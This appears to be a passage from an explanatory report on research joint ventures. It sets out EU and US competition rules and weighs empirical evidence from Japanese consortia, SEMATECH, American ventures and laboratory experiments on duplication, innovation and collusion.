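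Members can also exploit the results together. The exemption covers this for seven years, after which it again depends on market shares, according to Taylor Wessing's *New block exemption regulation for research and development agreements* (2023). An agreement above the 25% market-share threshold needs an individual assessment but isn't automatically illegal. Authorities can also withdraw the exemption if an agreement would substantially restrict competition in innovation, according to Bird & Bird's *The New EU Regime For Horizontal Agreements* (2023).

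The access rule excludes research cartels that plan together but don't share. Such cartels lowered the innovation probability in both example markets. The 25% share limit excludes ventures in Markets A and B, because each market has only two firms. It allows a two-firm venture in a market of eight equal firms. With Market A's demand and costs, such a venture would raise the innovation probability from 0.516 to 0.631, since the partners can still get ahead of six competitors. In this example, though, a venture raises the probability even with only one outside competitor. If two of three firms form a venture, the probability rises from 0.542 to 0.574, although their combined share is 67%. The limit is therefore a very cautious test of whether a venture helps innovation, though it also protects consumers against other risks.

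In the United States, the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* requires courts to judge research ventures under the "rule of reason", weighing all their effects on competition, including competition in research, instead of treating them as illegal in themselves. The Act sets no market-share limit. If members notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) of who they are and what the venture is for within 90 days of signing the agreement, successful claimants can recover only their actual losses, instead of the usual three times that amount. The U.S. Department of Justice notes that the rule of reason applies even without this notification.

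The Act does not cover agreements to divide markets or to exchange price and cost information that isn't needed for the research. Unlike the European rules, it does not require members to share the results with each other.

#### May a member keep searching alone?

The two laws differ on whether a member of a venture may also fund research privately, which matters in Market A. The venture there stops at projects that cost 10, but a member would gain 12 from a discovery that it didn't have to share. One member would therefore want to fund the projects between 0.500 and 0.545 privately. If it may do so, the innovation probability rises to 0.545, the same as with rivals, and the firms still avoid all duplication. Consumers then expect to gain 5.2, compared with 5.0 from the venture alone.

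The members would rather prohibit private projects, because the member that has them gains about 0.05 on average while the other loses about 0.14. The American Act does not protect a ban on members' other research unless they reasonably need it to prevent misuse of the venture's information or results. The only research bans that the European Regulation's introduction lists as severe restrictions are those covering unconnected fields, so the Regulation appears to leave members freer to stop each other from competing in the venture's own field while the joint work continues. On this point the American rule is better for innovation, at least if members can keep private and joint research apart. If they can't, a member might hold back its best ideas from the venture, and the ban might be worth having.

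#### Guidance in the United States

A rule of reason is hard to apply in advance, so firms rely on guidance from the antitrust agencies. The Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. On 23 February 2026 they opened a public inquiry into a replacement, as DLA Piper reported in *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). The FTC said the withdrawal had left industry without guidance, and it invited comments until 24 April.

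The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and don't appear to have issued new ones by early December. In November the Chamber asked antitrust experts about safety agreements between AI companies. Most of those quoted in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption but said guidance would be useful. Some suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department responds to firms that ask about a particular plan.

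The Act itself still applies, so research ventures are in a better position than other collaborations. But firms can't tell from it how the agencies would weigh a lower probability of innovation against wider use of the results, which is the main question in Market A.

### What could an authority check?

The easiest facts to establish are the terms of the contract and which competitors are outside the venture. An authority can read in the contract whether every member receives the results, whether members may do other research and when the venture ends. Sales figures are little help for a product that isn't on sale yet, but Norton Rose Fulbright notes that the European rules also allow research spending and research capabilities to count.

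It is harder, but possible, to establish whether competition is soft. In the linear model of price competition, the substitution parameter g equals the price diversion ratio, which competition authorities estimate when they review mergers. The earlier limits on g therefore apply to the share of one firm's lost sales that would go to the other. The limit is about 73% for a small innovation and 66% for one as large as in Markets A and B. These figures depend on linear demand, so an estimate well below them, such as 30%, would be much more reassuring than one of 65%.

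If the firms say a venture would help because money is scarce, their accounts will show whether they borrow for research and how much cash they have. The interest threshold is harder to check, because it depends on profits from an innovation that doesn't exist yet. Claims about leaks are easier to test, by looking at how long competitors took to copy earlier products.

Each laboratory's chance of success is probably the hardest thing to judge. A venture between firms with independent laboratories helps most when each laboratory would probably fail, so firms seeking approval have a reason to describe their prospects as poor.

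The most direct evidence may be the research plans. An authority could compare the projects that each firm intended to fund with those in the venture's plan. In Market A, the venture would drop projects that one of the firms had intended to fund and add none. In Market B, it would add projects that neither firm had planned. Firms could rewrite their plans to make a venture look better, so the comparison is most useful if they wrote their separate plans before they began to negotiate.

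## What have real joint ventures and experiments shown?

Researchers who study real joint ventures rarely see firms' research plans, and they can't observe what members would have done separately. Firms also choose whether to join, and those that do differ from those that don't. *R&D Spillovers through RJV Cooperation* (Banal-Estañol, Duso and colleagues, 2022) finds that American firms are more likely to join if they are large, do a lot of research and hold many patents. Such firms would probably have made more discoveries anyway, so simply comparing members with non-members makes ventures look better than they are.

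Failed searches also leave few records, so most studies measure patents or research spending. Spending is a poor guide to the chance of innovation, because a venture reduces spending in both Market A and Market B but makes innovation more likely only in Market B. Spending data can also be hard to get. *A Structural Model on the Impact of Prediscovery Licensing* (Siebert 2017) estimates firms' semiconductor research from their total research spending because the available data gave only the totals.

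Perfect records wouldn't remove the role of luck. Suppose researchers could assign ventures to markets at random and see every success and failure. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in Market B, where the innovation probability is 0.412 for rivals and 0.500 for a venture, they would need about 500 markets with ventures and 500 without. For the smaller difference in Market A, they would need about 1,900 of each. (These and the other calculations for particular markets are original.)

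### Government-backed consortia in Japan

*When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 2002), one of the broadest studies of innovation in ventures, covers about 145 consortia, joint projects between companies that the Japanese government sponsored from 1980 to 1992. The government usually paid part of the cost and tried, not always successfully, to get the results to every member. Branstetter and Sakakibara counted each member's patents in the technologies its consortium targeted, before, during and after the project, and compared them with the patents of similar firms that didn't take part.

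Members and non-members both patented more in a consortium's targeted technologies after it began, but members' patenting rose by more. In the comparison that best accounts for lasting differences between firms and between projects, the extra increase was about 5%. Comparisons that account for fewer of these differences give much larger effects. The 5% figure is based on US patents, which Japanese firms tended to seek only for their most promising ideas.

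Members' lead over other firms shrank between the fourth and eighth years, when a typical consortium was ending, and then grew again. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that firms were holding back discoveries. Many consortia owned any patents that came directly from the joint research, so a member could benefit by waiting until the project ended. The firms may also have needed time to build on the joint results in their own laboratories.

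Joining a consortium didn't always end duplication either. In interviews, firms said they often ran their own parallel programmes when a technology looked commercially promising. A member of the venture in Market A would be tempted to do the same.

#### Did it matter whether members were rivals?

Branstetter and Sakakibara measured rivalry by how often the members of each consortium met in 591 narrowly defined product markets. In one comparison, members of a consortium patented about 8% less when the rivalry among them was one standard deviation above average. (A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average, and the percentages here are calculated from the published estimates.) When the comparison allowed for all lasting differences between consortia as well as between firms, the estimate stayed about the same size but became too imprecise to rule out chance. In a smaller sample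 with survey data, more rivalry went with more patenting, but the estimate was again imprecise.

Similarity in technology had a more reliable effect. Consortia whose members patented in similar fields did better in every comparison, by about 14% for a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity. Branstetter and Sakakibara use this similarity to measure how much knowledge could flow between members. But firms that patent in the same fields are also the most likely to duplicate each other's projects, so the benefit could have come from sharing knowledge or from avoiding duplication.

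The rivalry result does not test whether ventures help when competition is soft, because two firms may meet in many markets and still sell products that buyers regard as quite different. A deeper problem is that the estimate comes mostly from comparing consortia with one another. Ventures in Markets A and B search equally far, so someone who compared only those ventures would conclude that the intensity of competition made no difference.

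The Japanese data give weak support to a narrower prediction, that a venture should search less if rivalry reduces what firms gain when they all have an innovation. The data may include too few ventures between close rivals to support a firmer conclusion, since the government often brought together firms that didn't compete directly.

Consortia also did better when their research was more basic, as rated by members' research managers in a survey. An increase of one standard deviation in this rating was associated with about a third more patenting. This fits the theory, because basic research is further from a product that members would compete to sell, and its results are more likely to leak if firms work separately.

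In an earlier study, *Japanese Research Consortia* (1997), Branstetter and Sakakibara found that firms that often took part in consortia spent more on research and got more out of it. A venture can raise spending when leaks would have discouraged firms from doing the research separately, but the subsidies could also explain part of the increase here.

### SEMATECH and its members' research budgets

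SEMATECH, the best-known American consortium, seems to have had the opposite effect on spending. Fourteen American chipmakers set it up in 1987 to improve semiconductor manufacturing technology, with a budget of about $200 million a year, roughly half of it from the Department of Defense. Each member had to contribute 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million (Irwin and Klenow, 1996, *High-tech R&D subsidies*). More than half of the 400 technical staff were on loan from member firms and worked together in Austin, Texas. These rules made it harder for members to leave the work to others, but the firms could still do any other research they liked.

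Irwin and Klenow tested two ideas about what SEMATECH did. One was that it committed firms to research they would otherwise have left to others because the results leak, which would raise members' total research spending. The other was that it let members share work each would otherwise have done separately, which would lower that spending.

Irwin and Klenow compared members of the Sematech research consortium with other American chip companies from 1970 to 1993, allowing for each firm's age, its usual level of research and changes that affected the whole industry. Their sample of 71 firms included only six of the consortium's 14 members. They reported that membership reduced research spending as a share of sales by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points. A fall of 1.4 points would be about $300 million a year, or 12% of what the members would otherwise have spent.

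Their model also gives a rough measure of duplication. It assumes that each dollar spent at SEMATECH replaced some amount of each member's own research spending. A fall of 1.4 points implies that this amount was about nine cents. It would have been a full dollar if every member would otherwise have done all of the consortium's research itself. Together, the 14 members saved about $1.20 for every dollar SEMATECH spent, and the government paid half of SEMATECH's spending.

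#### A second look at the figures

These estimates are shaky. Flamm and Wang reanalysed the same data in *SEMATECH Revisited* and found that the published table had switched the results for spending relative to sales with those for spending relative to assets. One estimate published as a fall of 1.04 points came out as 0.01 when they reran it. Twelve of the 71 companies weren't directly involved in making or designing chips.

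Flamm and Wang extended the data to 1998 and added 46 firms, but the results were no clearer. Among companies that made a broad range of chips, the estimated effect of SEMATECH membership was a rise of 1.2 points when all firms were weighted equally and a fall of 2.3 points when larger firms were given more weight. They still think SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat.

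They also argue that you can't tell from a fall or rise in spending why the firms cooperated. Joint planning can reduce research when little knowledge leaks, as in the research cartels described earlier, while sharing research can increase it. Suppose that each of two firms must do preliminary research costing 6 before it can start its own final project, which costs 5 and brings in 10. Neither firm would start alone, because the total cost is 11. If they share the preliminary research, each pays 3 plus 5, and both go ahead. Total spending rises from nothing to 16, even though the firms have only avoided duplication.

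It is harder still to say whether SEMATECH led to more innovation. Irwin and Klenow looked for an effect on productivity, but firms' productivity varied too much from year to year to reveal one. Intel, which contributed about $17 million a year, believed that SEMATECH had saved it $200 million to $300 million by improving its manufacturing. Three other members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that the consortium had turned from developing manufacturing processes to funding equipment makers.

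The remaining members of SEMATECH kept paying after government funding ended in 1996, and they paid more than before. Flamm and Wang regard this as the one certain sign that a substantial share of the members found the consortium valuable. It is good evidence that membership was worth the money to them, but much weaker evidence that the consortium made innovation more likely, because firms in Market A would also pay to keep a venture that makes a discovery less likely.

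Flamm and Wang describe a study by Horrigan of how share prices reacted when SEMATECH announced technical progress. Shares in members that both made and used chips, such as IBM, rose strongly, while shares in firms that only made chips, such as Intel, hardly moved. One possible reason is that competition takes away much of a chipmaker's gain when its rivals receive the same technology, while a computer maker benefits from better chips whoever makes them. Some non-members' shares also seemed to benefit, which suggests that knowledge was leaking out of the consortium.

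### How members respond to each other's research

Banal-Estañol and colleagues looked beyond SEMATECH to 458 registered ventures. Their data covered 830 American companies from 1985 to 2000, of which 185 joined at least one of these ventures. They asked what happened to a firm's research spending and stock-market value when other companies did more research. They distinguished companies that sold similar products from those that patented in similar fields, and checked whether the firm shared a venture with them.

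A firm's value tended to fall when its competitors did more research, but by less if the firm belonged to a venture. When competitors in the same venture increased their research by 10%, the firm did about 0.4% less research and was worth slightly more than if those competitors had been outside the venture.

These effects are small and have two possible explanations. Members may have stopped duplicating each other's work, or they may have stopped competing to make discoveries. Banal-Estañol and colleagues say they can't tell which. The same problem would arise in Market A, where a venture saves money in both ways and a company's accounts would show only the total saving.

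When venture partners that patented in similar fields did more research, a firm cut its own, but by less than it did in response to similar firms outside its ventures. Its market value also tended to be somewhat lower, so Banal-Estañol and colleagues conclude that these partners were doing more research than was best for the firms themselves. That shouldn't happen in a model where members plan all their research together, but real members plan only part of it together, as SEMATECH's did.

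The study makes a serious attempt to account for firms choosing whether to join. Its method relies on assumptions about how long unexpected changes in a firm's fortunes last, which the data can't really test, although a second method gave similar results. The study doesn't measure whether members discovered more.

### Choosing partners

In *Strategic Choice of Partners*, Röller, Siebert and Tombak note that most explanations of joint ventures emphasise sharing costs and dealing with leaks. They argue that firms of different sizes may also use ventures to shut out rivals and gain market power, and data on American ventures supported this explanation.

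A variation on Market A shows why a large firm might not want a small partner. Suppose the large firm's costs are already lower than the small firm's by half of what the innovation would save. If the large firm alone makes the discovery, it earns 25 and the small firm earns 0.25. If they share it, the large firm earns 16 and the small firm earns 6.25. Sharing lowers their combined profit by 3, whereas it would raise the combined profit of two equal firms in Market A by 1, so the small firm couldn't pay the large one enough to make it share.

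Ventures that exclude rivals can still help innovation. In the earlier example with four firms, two competing ventures were more likely to make the discovery than four firms working separately. So evidence that firms use ventures to gain an advantage over outsiders doesn't show whether those ventures lead to more discoveries.

Firms can also share technology without a joint venture. Siebert studied licensing among semiconductor firms and found that a licence agreed before a discovery works as insurance against uncertain research. Firms' choice between these licences and licences for existing technology depended on how closely related their technologies and products were. Some of the firms outside ventures may therefore have been sharing discoveries too, so their results don't reliably show what happens when firms compete in research.

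*Managing alliance portfolio interdependencies for innovation* (Frankort, Friedmann and Kavusan, 2026) compares two forms of cooperation among about 140 American biotechnology firms that formed around 600 research alliances between 1996 and 2000. Some alliances were contracts, and in others the partners set up a jointly owned company. Jointly owned companies led to more innovation than contracts when the new partner's resources complemented those the firm already had access to through other alliances, while contracts led to more when the resources were similar.

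If that result applies more widely, a venture's legal form affects what it discovers, an effect that none of the models includes. But Frankort and colleagues compare one kind of alliance with another, so their results don't show what the firms would have discovered alone.

### Do ventures help firms keep prices high?

Firms that have agreed to keep prices high are each tempted to undercut the other. Miyagiwa (2009) explains in *Collusion and Research Joint Ventures* how sharing an innovation can make this temptation easier to resist. If only one firm has a discovery, the resulting inequality tends to break up their agreement, and sharing the discovery keeps the firms equal.

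Suppose two firms face Market A's demand and costs but compete on price, and each needs a year to react when the other undercuts it. If both have the innovation, they can earn 20.25 a year between them by colluding and nothing by competing. A firm that undercuts gets the whole 20.25 for one year, instead of half, and then earns nothing. Collusion can therefore last if the firms value next year's profit at least half as much as this year's.

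If only one firm has the innovation, it can earn 18 a year by competing. Collusion would add only 2.25 a year, and the innovator would have to share that with its rival, which could make 6.75 in one year by undercutting it. Even if the innovator supplied the whole market and paid its rival to stay out, collusion would last only if the firms valued next year's profit at least three quarters as much as this year's.

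Brunner and colleagues cite two studies of whether American ventures have led to collusion, one by Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2014) and one by Sovinsky. Duso and his co-authors looked at market shares. If members of a venture cut their costs and keep competing, they should win customers from other firms. Members whose share falls instead are probably holding back sales to raise prices.

For example, suppose two of four equal firms in a market like Market A form a venture and cut their costs by a quarter as much as Market A's innovation would. Their combined share rises from 50% to 65% if they still compete with each other, but falls to 44% if they act as one seller. A fall in share is therefore a sign of collusion, but a rise doesn't rule it out, because a larger cost reduction could raise their share even if they were colluding.

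Duso and his co-authors found signs of collusion where several ventures linked direct competitors in large networks. This is a reason to look at all the ventures that competitors share, instead of judging each new one separately. Ventures between firms that didn't compete seemed to make their members more efficient.

Sovinsky studied a 1993 policy change in which the Justice Department made it easier for the first member of a cartel to escape prosecution by confessing. The change made collusion riskier but left the research benefits of joining a venture the same. Firms then became less likely to join, which suggests that some had been joining partly to collude.

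Both studies offer indirect evidence, since neither documents firms agreeing on prices. But they use different methods and reach similar conclusions, so it looks doubtful that close rivals in a joint venture keep competing as hard as before, as we had assumed. If they compete less, a higher probability of innovation no longer guarantees that consumers benefit, as the earlier example of a colluding venture in Market A showed.

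### Laboratory experiments

An experimenter can decide who may cooperate and can set the profits, which solves two of the main problems with studies of real ventures. Suetens (2008) used this approach to study collusion. Pairs of participants acted as competing firms and chose both research and prices. Pairs who could make binding agreements about research also tended to keep prices higher. The participants' earlier relationships or industries can't explain this result. It is less certain that managers with more money at stake and competition law to worry about would behave the same way.

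Other experiments, such as Silipo's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Patent Races* (2005), examine when competitors choose to cooperate, not whether cooperation leads to more discoveries.

The project-choice model would be easy to test in a laboratory. Pairs of participants could choose which of 100 boxes to open, with one prize hidden at random and each box more expensive than the last. In some pairs, participants would choose separately and keep what they found. In others, they would choose together and share what they found. Half of the pairs would receive payoffs from Market A and the rest from Market B.

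| | Boxes opened by at least one person, choosing separately | Boxes opened, choosing together |
|---|---|---|
| Market A payoffs | 51 to 55 | 50 |
| Market B payoffs | 40 to 41 | 50 |

The ranges allow for differences in how well the separate players divide up the middle boxes. Counting the boxes opened in every round, whether or not anyone found the prize, would require far fewer rounds than counting only successes. The difference should be fairly easy to detect in Market B, but poor coordination could hide it almost completely in Market A.

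### Which predictions remain untested?

The field studies give some support to the predictions that ventures can reduce members' research spending and that they work better when members have knowledge worth sharing. None directly measures duplication, because none records which projects the members would have funded separately. The nine-cent figure for SEMATECH is only inferred from total spending, and the estimate behind it is unstable.

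Drug development would be a good place to measure duplication, since companies often have to register their clinical trials. A researcher could count how many companies were testing drugs against the same biological target and see whether firms that formed a venture dropped overlapping projects or added new targets. But trials start late, so the count would miss duplication in earlier laboratory work.

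None of these studies tests the most important prediction, that a venture raises the probability of innovation when competition is soft and lowers it when competition is fiercer. The Japanese study comes closest, but it measures how often members meet in product markets, not what a lone innovator would gain. The studies also leave open whether ventures help most when each laboratory will probably fail, and whether they delay discoveries that patents would protect. The evidence on financing described earlier suggests that cooperation makes firms depend less on their own cash, but not that pooling budgets leads them to try more approaches.

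A direct test of the prediction about soft competition would compare ventures in markets where customers switch easily between the members' products with ventures in markets where they don't. It would also need similar markets without ventures, to show what rivals find when they work separately. The hardest part would be finding out which approaches each firm tried, including the ones that failed. A government that pays for part of a venture's research could require the members to record this, and could ask the applicants it turned down for the same information.
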